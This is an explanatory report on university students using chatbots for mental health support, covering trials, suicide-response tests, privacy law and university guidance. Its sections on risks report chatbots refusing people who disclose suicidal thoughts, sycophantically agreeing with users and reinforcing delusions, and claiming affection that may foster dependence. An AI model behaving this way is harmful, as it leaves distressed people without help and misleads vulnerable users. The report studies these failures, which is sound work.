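Many chatbot studies are far smaller than these. Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, report a feasibility study at a Swiss university, which means a study of whether students will use a tool at all. Counsellors offered the Safespace app to 100 students from March 2024, and the numbers then shrank quickly:

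- 47 accepted
- 42 completed the opening survey
- 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse
- 6 completed the follow-up survey

The researchers could compare symptoms before and after for at most six students, and they had no comparison group. They sensibly didn't claim that the app improved anyone's mental health, because all six could have recovered or got worse for reasons unrelated to it.

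The study was also useful for planning a large trial, and 20 students were enough for that purpose. Five students complained of technical problems, including a complicated installation, and others forgot about the app. Students used it mostly between ten at night and nine in the morning, when no counsellor is available. Several liked being able to write their thoughts down and get a reply between counselling sessions, though one found it odd to open up to a chatbot and would have preferred to talk to a friend. Before the study began, the researchers tested the chatbot on 100 posts from mental health forums. They found that some replies were gibberish and others hinted at a diagnosis, and they fixed both problems.

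The study had too few students to measure anything precisely. The 20 active users were 48 per cent of the 42 who enrolled, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Sessions in which students opened up emotionally were more common among those with more depressive symptoms (99 per cent against 84 per cent), but that compares 8 students with 12. All the students were already visiting the counselling office, some of them for career advice, and some of the study's authors are affiliated with the company that makes Safespace.

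### Do the results apply to ChatGPT?

Kai, Flourish, Sam and Safespace are chatbots built for emotional support. University of Florida's *Ph.D. student investigates mental health AI chatbots tailored to college students* (2026) describes a review of such chatbots in which eight of nine studies with college students reported significant improvements in outcomes such as anxiety, depression, wellbeing or academic stress. The review excluded general-purpose chatbots, so its results don't show whether using ChatGPT improves students' mental health.

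Some trials have used general-purpose chatbots, but not necessarily for anything like student support. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants of all ages. In one of them, ChatGPT helped explain knee surgery to 55 patients, whose average age was 73, while doctors interpreted its answers. Even if this made the patients less anxious about their operation, it would be weak evidence that chatbots help students who can't sleep.

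The average effect across the 14 trials was 0.30 standard deviations, and the interval around it only just excluded zero. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. It ran from −0.85, a substantial worsening, to 1.67, a very large benefit. Because the results varied so much, the average is a poor guide to how a particular chatbot will affect a particular group.

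There is a reasonable case that the student results still apply to general-purpose chatbots. Purpose-built chatbots often run on the same models as general-purpose ones. Flourish used OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and Safespace used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI also offered in ChatGPT. A student who asks ChatGPT for help with anxious thoughts would probably get much the same suggestions as these apps give, such as questioning the thought or trying a breathing exercise. General-purpose models have also improved a great deal since 2024. The ELIZA comparison is tentative evidence that much of the benefit comes from describing a problem and getting a sympathetic reply. If so, students can get that benefit from any competent chatbot.

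One argument against the claim that AI support improves students' mental health is that the trials tested whole services, not just models. The makers of Flourish had psychologists write its instructions, and added reminders, a library of activities and software that scans for signs of risk. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, Kai has a human support team on hand at all hours and alerts it to signs of acute distress. Campellone and colleagues (2025), who tested a generative version of Woebot, presented their technical and conversational guardrails as a blueprint for building a safe product. None of the trials removed such features, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would remain without them.

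The participants were also different. Shoshani and colleagues recruited students with mild to moderate distress, and the Swiss counsellors did not offer Safespace to anyone they judged to be at high risk. In the Bath survey, use was highest among students with very low wellbeing. These trials might have turned away some of those students, for whom a chatbot's response in a crisis matters most.

Patterns of use also differ. Kai users followed a programme with a beginning and an end, and averaged 83 minutes a week, spread over three days. Students follow no such programme with ChatGPT, so a single trial result is unlikely to describe them all.

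Short-term relief seems the benefit most likely to carry over to ChatGPT. It occurred even with Sam, which offered friendly conversation but no course of treatment, and it needs little more than a warm, sensible reply. A lasting fall in anxiety is more doubtful, because the best evidence for it comes from Kai, a structured programme with regular exercises and encouragement to keep going. ChatGPT may have the same effect, but the Kai results don't show that it does.

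A direct test would randomly assign students to ordinary ChatGPT, a purpose-built chatbot or a good self-help booklet, and follow them for at least a term. Keeping the booklet group away from chatbots would be difficult, because 95 per cent of the undergraduates in HEPI's poll already used AI for something. Existing trials may have the same problem, since students on the Kai waiting list could presumably still use ChatGPT. If a quarter of them did, and it helped them as much as Kai would have, Kai's true advantage over using no chatbot would be about 2.9 points on the anxiety scale instead of 2.15. Researchers can at least ask students in every group which tools they used.

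Ethics are a harder obstacle to running a trial. An ethics committee would probably insist that the researchers exclude students at high risk and watch the rest for signs of crisis. Those precautions would be right, but they would prevent the trial from studying what it was meant to study, students using a chatbot alone and without monitoring.

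## What are the risks to safety and privacy?

In the University of Bath's announcement, the survey team highlighted three risks: inaccurate information, poor responses to people in crisis, and loss of privacy. Chatbots can also agree too readily with a user's beliefs, and some people may come to depend on them. Researchers usually exclude high-risk students from trials, so most of the evidence on how chatbots respond to these students comes from test prompts, chat logs and hospital records.

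### Inaccurate information

A language model can produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, which makes the errors harder to notice. The model also has no information about the student beyond what they type. A student who asks whether to stop taking an antidepressant that makes them drowsy may get advice that is sound in general but wrong for them, because they didn't mention their dose or medical history.

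Chatbots make mistakes about where to get help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, describes a test of 29 general-purpose and mental health chatbots. Most offered emergency resources when a user seemed at risk of suicide, but they often gave inaccurate details. Another study in the review found evidence-based suicide prevention content in only 4 per cent of replies to questions about suicide. The reviewers suspected that chatbots had become too cautious to give much useful information.

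Accurate information can also be bad for the person who asked for it. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested whether models stopped using language about dieting and restriction when a prompt mentioned an eating disorder. The models did this better for anorexia and bulimia than for binge-eating disorder or orthorexia, a harmful fixation on eating healthily. Tips on "clean" eating are harmless to most students but could make orthorexia worse. The models included Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small and fairly old, so the results are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would make the same mistake.

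### Responses to signs of suicide risk

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of chatbots' crisis responses. The test, run on 9 to 11 March 2026, covered five chatbots: GPT-5.3 (the model behind ChatGPT), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. It used 30 questions about suicide, which 13 clinicians had rated by how much harm a direct answer could do. The safest questions were requests for public statistics, and the riskiest were requests for information that could make an attempt more dangerous.

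The researchers asked each model each question 100 times through its website and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their products. This produced 30,000 replies. Another language model judged whether each reply answered the question directly, and its judgments matched those of human raters on 96.3 per cent of a sample of 300.

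| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers on the websites | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |

Chatbot companies can add filters and extra instructions to their own websites, which would explain most of the gap. A student who uses a wellbeing app built on the same model gets similar protection only if the app's maker adds it.

The 4.6 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. The very-high-risk group had only six, and one of them accounted for 125 of the 138 direct answers on the websites. Direct answers aren't always harmful either, since some of the high-risk questions concern facts that public health researchers publish. But about a quarter of the websites' direct answers to questions in the top two risk groups did not refer the user to a helpline or a professional.

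Each test was also a single message, whereas a student might mention suicidal thoughts only after an hour of talking about something else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since March, so the figures may not describe the chatbots students use now.

A chatbot can also do harm by refusing to engage. One of the 30 questions came from a person who had suicidal thoughts and wanted advice, and the right response was a direct answer. Four of the five websites answered directly at least 90 per cent of the time. The fifth never did, although a reply that only gave a link to a helpline would have counted as indirect.

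In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied why AI replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts go wrong. Across eight models, the main problem was that they gave too little attention to the disclosure, and the second was that they refused to help. Inside six models, the researchers found signs that the mechanism for refusing dangerous requests may also cause refusals to people in distress. If so, a model may treat "I want to die" much like a request for help with a crime.

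Suppressing that mechanism made the models engage more, but it did not reliably make their replies safer. Giving the models a protocol developed by clinicians reduced both risk and refusals, which suggests that models need guidance on what to say.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd and Vaz, 2025) found a related problem in OLMo-2-32b, an open research model. As signs of risk built up over a conversation, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Students who go to a chatbot because they don't want to burden anyone could easily take this as a rejection.

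Newer models are not always safer. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the purpose-built chatbot Ash. When prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, 12 per cent of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.1, 29 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 0.4 per cent for Ash. For eating disorders, the figures were 18, 58, 54 and 8.4 per cent. The study appears to come from Ash's maker, which had an interest in Ash doing well, but that would not explain why the two later OpenAI models did worse than GPT-5. OpenAI has since replaced all three.

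### Excessive agreement and delusions

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. It can arise because companies train models partly on users' reactions, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney, describes how OpenAI withdrew one update after four days and blamed the update's sycophancy on a training reward based on users' approval.

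A student might tell a chatbot that friends have stopped inviting them out because everyone secretly dislikes them. A good friend might ask what happened, but a sycophantic chatbot would offer sympathy without questioning the belief, and the student's next message would build on it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of 4,200 simulated conversations with six models, proposes that something similar happens with delusions, where each claim a model leaves unchallenged makes it harder for the model to object later. The model may therefore recognise a crisis and still not intervene.

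Journalists often call the most serious cases "AI psychosis". According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), this is not a recognised diagnosis, and the people affected mostly have delusions, not hallucinations or disordered thinking.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people who had been through such an episode. About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether AI had become conscious. The logs held about 391,000 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Such use is very different from asking ChatGPT about exam stress a few times a term.

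*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts, apparently from the same collection of logs. Each model received a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checked the reply for 16 behaviours. The table shows how often four groups of these behaviours occurred.

| Replies from... | Delusional content | Sycophancy | Talk of a relationship with the user | Helping with harm |
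|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% | under 1% |

The first row overstates the progress. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, which did much better when the researchers ran it again. They had picked these excerpts because the original replies were bad, and a model that gives a terrible reply once will often give a better one on a second try. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

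Other companies' models varied. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70 per cent of replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1 per cent. These rates come from some of the worst conversations the researchers could find, so they do not apply to ordinary use. The automated judge also matched human ratings only about 78 per cent of the time.

When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 per cent with the standard excerpts to 41.1 per cent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A test with single prompts, such as the one by Cantor and colleagues, would not detect this effect of conversation length.

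### Dependence

Dependence is the least well-documented of these risks. The chatbots in the delusion logs often claimed affection for the user or a bond with them, which could plausibly keep a lonely person talking. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

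It is unclear from that figure whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or whether isolated people were more likely to use it. It is also unclear whether heavy use led some people in the survey by Ueda and colleagues to see a professional less often. Dependence is a reasonable worry for the small group who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, but there is little sign of it among the much larger number who use one occasionally.

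### What OpenAI reports about users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week, about 0.15 per cent of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* converts these shares to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT reportedly had at the time.

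Bath invited about 22,200 students to its survey. If all of them used ChatGPT every week and the first rate applied to them, about 33 would show such signs in any one week. The real number could be quite different, because students are not typical of ChatGPT's users worldwide.

Conversations like these are rare, so small errors in detecting them can distort the estimate badly. Take an invented case with a million users, of whom 700 are in crisis. Suppose that software detects 90 per cent of the people in crisis and wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

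- correct flags: 0.9 × 700 = 630
- false flags: 0.001 × 999,300 = about 1,000
- share of users flagged: about 0.16 per cent, when the true rate is 0.07 per cent

OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved. The figures also measure users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on them, so someone who was already suicidal and got a helpful reply counts the same as someone whom the conversation made worse.

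OpenAI has added several safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had begun passing some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before replying, and that it planned to let users name trusted contacts. By October 2025 it had also widened access to crisis helplines and added reminders to take breaks. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections, but most university students are adults and would not normally use it.

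On OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27 to 92 per cent. OpenAI wrote the test and defined a good response, and the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The improvement is probably real, because Moore and colleagues also found that later OpenAI models did much better than GPT-4o, but a score of 91 per cent does not mean that 91 per cent of users in crisis get a good reply.

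A chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information and still respond badly to someone in despair. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and it later reported that they were more than 95 per cent reliable. Moore and colleagues found that length still mattered for GPT-5.4, a more recent model, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's test used conversations in which people asked for instructions for self-harm. In Moore and colleagues' independent test, GPT-5.4 hardly ever helped with harm either, but it tried to talk the person out of it less often as conversations got longer.

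### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states, the states' chief legal officers, filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, set out the main allegations:

- OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, particularly to parents
- ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence
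- the company used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people using the product and make them dependent on it
- it collected children's data without proper consent

Arizona alleged that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

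Families and individuals have also sued. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases in California. In one of them, a father alleges that conversations with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. He told KQED that the conversations had made the boy believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

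The courts have yet to decide whether these allegations are true. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. Fortune noted that the incidents in the states' complaints may all predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states answered that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

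The states brought their cases largely under consumer protection law. To win, they need to show that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, not how often ChatGPT harms them.

### Why individual cases cannot give a rate of harm

A lawsuit can establish that ChatGPT contributed to one person's death, which would matter even if it were the only case. But the number of such cases cannot show how dangerous ChatGPT is for students in general. Some people who use chatbots would have reached a crisis without them, and lawsuits don't count any users who avoided a crisis because of a chatbot.

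To estimate how often a chatbot causes serious harm, researchers need to know how many people used it, how many of them came to serious harm, and how many would have come to harm anyway. Suppose that 100,000 students use AI for support and 60 have a serious crisis within a year. If 50 crises occur among 100,000 similar students who don't use it, AI may have caused 10 additional crises, but if 70 occur, it may have prevented 10.

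Hospital records give a better count than lawsuits, but they still lack the right comparison. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

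The 0.013 per cent is a share of patients, not of chatbot users. It misses anyone whose clinician never asked about chatbots and anyone who never reached the hospital. It also can't show how many of the 28 would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues thought their figure fitted OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, but theirs covers patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers ChatGPT users in a single week, so the resemblance means very little.

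Seventeen of the 28 people were having their first psychotic episode, and the median age was 27.5. This matters for universities because first episodes often occur in early adulthood, when many people are students, and a person in the early stages may not yet have a diagnosis or a doctor who could warn them.

To measure the rate directly, researchers would have to follow chatbot users and similar non-users for long enough to count serious outcomes in both groups. They would need about 860,000 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 50 crises per 100,000 students. A study of more common outcomes, such as a marked worsening of depression, could be much smaller. For now, there is good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously, but no reliable estimate of how often students come to harm as a result.

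### What happens to a student's message

When someone types a worry into a chatbot, the message goes to a company, even though it can feel like writing in a diary. Encryption normally protects the message as it travels over the internet, but the company has to be able to read it for its computers to generate a reply.

The provider usually saves conversations in the student's account history, and some chatbots also carry details from one conversation into later ones. A housemate or partner who picks up the student's unlocked phone can read months of these conversations without any hacking.

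Software may then analyse what the student wrote. OpenAI, for example, must have examined conversations for signs of suicidal planning to estimate how many users show them. Such monitoring lets a company offer a helpline at the right moment, but it also means that even a student's most private messages are examined. Employees or contractors may also read some conversations, for example to investigate a safety alert or check the quality of replies.

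A company may also use conversations to train later models. Whether it does depends on the provider, the type of account and the settings, and companies change their terms from time to time. A student's personal account may have different protections from one that their university provides. Models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data, though training does not store messages in a form that other users can look up.

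Companies often remove names before they use conversations in this way, but that may not make a student anonymous. A message could mention a course, a hall of residence, a rowing club and a sister's illness, and few people would fit all four. Moore and colleagues had this problem with their chat logs. They used software to remove identifying details, then had eight people check the excerpts by hand. They decided that they could not reliably anonymise longer stretches of conversation, and did not release the data.

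Deleting a chat removes it from the student's screen, but the provider may keep a copy for a time for security or legal reasons. The provider also can't easily remove a conversation's influence on a model already trained on it. A court can also order a provider to keep chats despite deletion. In 2025, a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, although the users who wrote them weren't involved in the dispute.

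Courts can also order a company to hand over conversations, and people can submit their own as evidence. Few people expect their messages to be read as closely as in the San Francisco case, where the father counted certain words in his son's conversations with ChatGPT and found they had appeared 32 times in three sessions.

### How a counsellor's duty differs

Professional ethics and the law both require counsellors to keep what a student says confidential, with some exceptions. Counsellors may tell someone else if they believe the student or another person is at serious risk, and they may have to disclose information if a court orders it or if they learn of a terrorist plot. They also discuss their work with a supervisor, normally without naming the student. A good counsellor explains all this at the first session.

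Neither a counsellor nor a chatbot offers complete secrecy. But a counsellor's duty of confidentiality exists for the client's benefit, and the client can ask the counsellor what would happen if they said a particular thing. A chatbot provider's obligations come mostly from its own terms and general law, and the provider may want to use the conversation for its own purposes, such as improving its product.

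The exceptions also protect students. A counsellor who fears for a student's life can ring a doctor or an ambulance, while a general-purpose chatbot can usually only urge the student to call. Some students may prefer the chatbot for that reason. OpenAI's plan for trusted contacts would bring ChatGPT a little closer to what a counsellor can do, with the same compromise between privacy and safety.

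### How UK law treats the conversation

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 govern how companies handle personal data in Britain. They also apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK, including providers based in California.

The UK GDPR puts information about a person's physical or mental health in a special category with stronger protection. A company needs a lawful basis to use any personal data, and to use health data it must also meet one of several further conditions, such as having the person's explicit consent. The message "I've been on sertraline since March and I still can't get out of bed" clearly contains health data. "I can't face the library today" is harder to classify, but a company that used it to infer depression would probably be handling health data too.

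These rules are hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. A counselling service knows that it will receive health data and can ask for consent at the start. Students can ask ChatGPT about statistics or self-harm, and its provider can't know in advance which it will be. Students also write about other people. A student who describes a flatmate's eating disorder gives the company health data about someone who hasn't consented and may never find out.

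Data protection law gives students the right to ask for a copy of their data, to object to some uses of it and, in many circumstances, to have it erased. They can complain to the regulator if a company refuses. But most of these rights help only after a student has shared the data, and the law does not create a confidential relationship like that between a counsellor and a client.

### Do privacy assurances and warnings help?

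A company could tell students about these limits before they start typing. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* reports an experiment on the effect of such messages. In March and April 2026, 768 college students read about an imaginary chatbot, which was described as introduced by their university to answer questions about stress, sleep and where to find help. The researchers, who work at Chinese institutions, randomly divided the students into four groups of 192.

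One group read only the basic description. The second also read a privacy assurance that the chatbot would collect as little personal information as possible, protect mental health data and explain how it handled that data. The third read a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that users in severe distress should contact a professional or the emergency services. The fourth read both messages. All the students then answered questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

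| Messages in the description | Sense of privacy | "Calibrated" trust | Risk of relying too much on AI | Willingness to seek professional help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.34 | 3.34 | 3.10 | 3.34 |
| Privacy assurance | 3.92 | 3.55 | 3.03 | 3.39 |
| Warning | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.66 | 3.77 |
| Both | 4.04 | 3.98 | 2.42 | 3.96 |

The warning raised students' willingness to seek professional help by about half a point on average, while the privacy assurance alone made almost no difference. Students who read a warning were also slightly more willing to use the chatbot for suitable purposes (3.48 against 3.28), which may reassure companies that worry a warning would put people off.

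Calibrated trust, meaning confidence in the chatbot combined with an awareness of its limits, was highest among students who read both messages, at 0.64 points above the group that read neither. This result is less impressive than it looks because a message that listed the chatbot's limits was almost bound to raise the score. The result for seeking help has a similar weakness, because the researchers told students to contact a professional if they were in severe distress and then asked whether they would. No one in the experiment used a chatbot or had to decide whether to ring a counsellor, and a desperate student may ignore a warning they read months earlier.

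The privacy result is more worrying because a short statement raised students' sense of privacy by about 0.6 points, even though the chatbot did not exist and had no data practices to judge. The statement also made students more willing to use the chatbot (3.66 against 3.28). A company that handled data badly could presumably get the same effect with the same words. The researchers instead recommended a notice stating what the chatbot collects, whether it stores conversations, who can see them, how long it keeps them and how to delete them. They recommended that students see this notice before the chatbot invites them to talk about how they feel.

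## What are universities and regulators doing about it?

The University of Bath has so far responded mainly by writing guidance on the benefits and risks of using AI for wellbeing support, and on when to seek further help. Nic Streatfield, its Director of Student Support and Safeguarding, said in the university's announcement that it wrote the guidance because students were already using AI this way. Regulators have done less about the chatbots that most students use. As of late 2026, UK medical device rules do not usually apply to ChatGPT, and it is unclear how far online safety law applies.

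### Bath's guidance for students

Student Support staff wrote the guide with help from the department where Lambert works and comments from student Wellbeing Ambassadors. In the guide, the University of Bath tells students that it is always better to share a worry with a qualified person they trust, then explains how to use AI more safely if they choose to.

The university accepts AI for what it calls low-risk wellbeing needs and, as a general rule, advises students to use it for reflection and not for decisions. It gives sample prompts that students can use to have a chatbot list their concerns about a course before they see an academic adviser, or help them describe how they have been feeling. Students can also ask for a plan for a week crowded with study, paid work and sport, or for ways to calm down when stressed.

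The guide advises students not to use AI in a crisis, when they are thinking about harming themselves, or to decide whether they need urgent help. It also advises them not to treat AI as a therapist or doctor, or follow its advice to stop medication or avoid professionals. For those situations, the guide lists people to contact, including Be Well – Talk Now, a 24-hour phone line for psychological support. Bath students can therefore talk to a person instead of a chatbot even at night, if they know about the line and are willing to call.

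The table compares the guide with what students reported in the survey.

| What respondents used AI for | What the university accepts | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice when distressed | General coping ideas for everyday stress | Any use in a crisis |
| Understanding their mental health | Help with describing feelings | Treating a reply as a diagnosis |
| A personal therapist or coach | Planning and preparing for conversations | Treating AI as a therapist |

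Much of what students reported could fall on either side of these lines, depending on how bad they felt at the time. Students have to decide whether a problem is low-risk before typing anything, which is difficult because someone who has felt low for months may have stopped noticing how serious their problem is.

The privacy advice is sensible but hard to follow exactly. The university tells students to leave out their full name, student number, address and phone number, other people's names, and anything they would not want a company to store or review. It also tells them never to share "highly personal, identifiable, or sensitive information". But a student who asks for help describing their feelings, as one of the sample prompts suggests, has to share something personal. A more workable rule would be to describe the problem but leave out details that could identify anyone.

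The university adds that it does not monitor students' private use of AI, so it cannot step in if a chatbot gives unsafe information. This may reassure students who don't want the university to know how they feel. The guide mentions Microsoft's Copilot, which many universities provide through student accounts, but does not explain whether using it through such an account counts as private.

### Is advice enough?

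Most of the 8.6 per cent of respondents who used AI as a therapist or coach were using it in a way the university now advises against. The advice will probably change the behaviour of only a few of them.

One reason is that students have to see the guide. Wonkhe reported that 37 per cent of respondents in the Cibyl study got mental health information or advice through their university, down from 41 per cent a year earlier, and 30 per cent got it through social media. If 40 per cent of the roughly 174 students who used AI as a therapist or coach read the guide, and a quarter of those readers stopped, that would be only about 17 students.

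The warning tested in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* made students more willing to seek professional help, but only in answers they gave right after reading it. The guide also doesn't address some of the reasons students give for preferring a chatbot, such as not wanting to burden anyone.

Advice can still help students who keep using ChatGPT. They might leave out a flatmate's name, check a claim about medication with a pharmacist, or save the number of the phone line. The university could make this more likely by sending the guide to everyone waiting for a counselling appointment, when they are most likely to need it. The careers service Prospects gives students similar advice, so the content is not unusual, but getting students to read it at the right moment is harder.

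### What mental health advisers see

The staff who support students with mental health difficulties are unsure how to respond. Rachel Spacey, head of research at the University Mental Health Advisers Network, described a survey of 128 members covering the 2024/25 academic year. She said that when members described how AI affected their students, they most often mentioned students using it like a counsellor or therapist, for anything from reassurance to help with anxiety.

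Members thought AI might be useful for self-help but worried about students relying on it. One adviser knew of a student who used it as a form of self-harm, and another had heard occasional stories of AI suggesting methods of suicide. The first adviser admitted that the profession was still learning how to work with the problem.

About 16 per cent of the network's 800 or so members took part, and those with a worrying story may have been keener to answer. Advisers also see students who already have difficulties, so their accounts are poor evidence of what happens to most students who use AI, though better evidence of what staff need help with.

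Only 57 per cent of members said their university had an AI policy or guidance for students, and 29 per cent did not know. The question covered AI in general, and most university policies concern coursework, so the share with guidance on mental health is probably much lower. Jim Dickinson wrote in the Wonkhe article that almost none of the policy attention had gone to what a chatbot is good for when a student is anxious.

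Rules on coursework can affect students' mental health too. In the past academic year, 38 per cent of members had supported students whose university had penalised them for using AI. Some students found the investigations overwhelming, particularly if they felt falsely accused. Others had stopped using assistive software paid for by their Disabled Students' Allowance, in case it broke the rules. Spacey asked whether universities were involving students and mental health staff when they wrote these policies.

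### HEPI's recommendations

Stephenson and Armstrong made six recommendations in HEPI's report on its student poll. Five are for universities:

- give all students an introduction to AI, including its limitations
- consider teaching AI knowledge and skills as part of the curriculum
- publish clear guidance on the use of AI in each assessment
- make sure every student can use the AI tools that a course needs
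- give staff AI training and time to develop their skills

None of the five is about mental health. The sixth is for the Higher Education Mental Health Implementation Taskforce, which the government set up to improve mental health support at universities. Stephenson and Armstrong want the taskforce to support research into how using AI for friendship, company, advice or loneliness affects students.

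Asking for research is reasonable when the evidence is so thin, but results could take years, and students are already using chatbots. Universities could act on the first recommendation sooner. An introduction that already covers why AI makes mistakes in essays could spend ten minutes on why it makes mistakes about medication. This would reach students who would never look up a wellbeing page.

### Training staff to ask about AI

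Counsellors who ask students about sleep and drinking could also ask whether they talk to a chatbot, what they discuss with it, and whether its replies have ever worried them. This is worth asking because students seldom volunteer the information. In the American follow-up survey, nearly two thirds of young people who had asked AI for mental health advice had told nobody.

Researchers behind the Mass General Brigham study of college students made a similar argument. According to Neuroscience News, they said universities could not simply ignore or ban AI, and that campus health services should find out how students use it alongside or in place of care. Dickinson focused more on lecturers, since more students now confide in them. He argued that it matters whether a lecturer knows where to send a student, and whether the student is then referred to a person or given a link.

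Asking students about their use of AI takes time, and it is of little use if staff don't know what to do with the answer. A student whose tutor asks may also assume that the tutor suspects cheating, especially at a university that has been investigating people for it. Counsellors and mental health advisers are therefore better placed to start asking than academic staff. They could include a question or two in a first appointment, which would take little time.

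### Providing a vetted chatbot

A university could check a purpose-built chatbot and offer it to students, hoping they would use it instead of ChatGPT. Lambert sees "enormous potential" for AI to make mental health support more accessible, personalised and engaging, but in the announcement he did not recommend that universities buy a chatbot. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, sees potential value in well-designed, purpose-built tools if providers deploy them responsibly.

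The Kai trial gives some support to this option, and Kai also has staff who respond when a user seems to be in danger. HEPI's recommendation on access to AI tools is based on a similar idea. Stephenson and Armstrong argue that if universities supply the tools, they can steer students towards more ethical or "ring-fenced" ones. Their argument is about coursework, but it could also apply to wellbeing.

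The main difficulty is choosing a product. Stanford HAI's *The complexities of governing mental health AI* warns that many purpose-built tools have no validated results and that few of their makers have tested them rigorously. Students also may not use the product. Many in the Safespace study barely did, and a university's own app may carry more stigma than a commercial one.

A university that supplied a chatbot would also find it harder to disclaim responsibility for students' conversations with it. It would have to decide who reads alerts overnight and what that person may do about them. Otherwise, it would effectively be buying the product without the alerts, the feature that most distinguishes it from ChatGPT.

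### Spending on people

Kieran Phelan, the Nottingham senior tutor, gives the fullest argument for more human contact. In his HEPI post, he argued that students who can't get help from their university look for it online instead. He also thinks campuses have become less sociable, and blames recorded lectures, anonymous mass teaching and the loss of places to meet. If he is right, more counselling would deal with only part of the problem.

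Spacey also stressed human connection, as has BACP, the counsellors' professional body. Its Chief Experience Officer, Ben Kay, said in *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026) that technology should strengthen and complement human care, not replace it. Both organisations represent people who provide such care, but the Cibyl study found that many students also value meeting someone in person, both for counselling and in mentor and buddy schemes.

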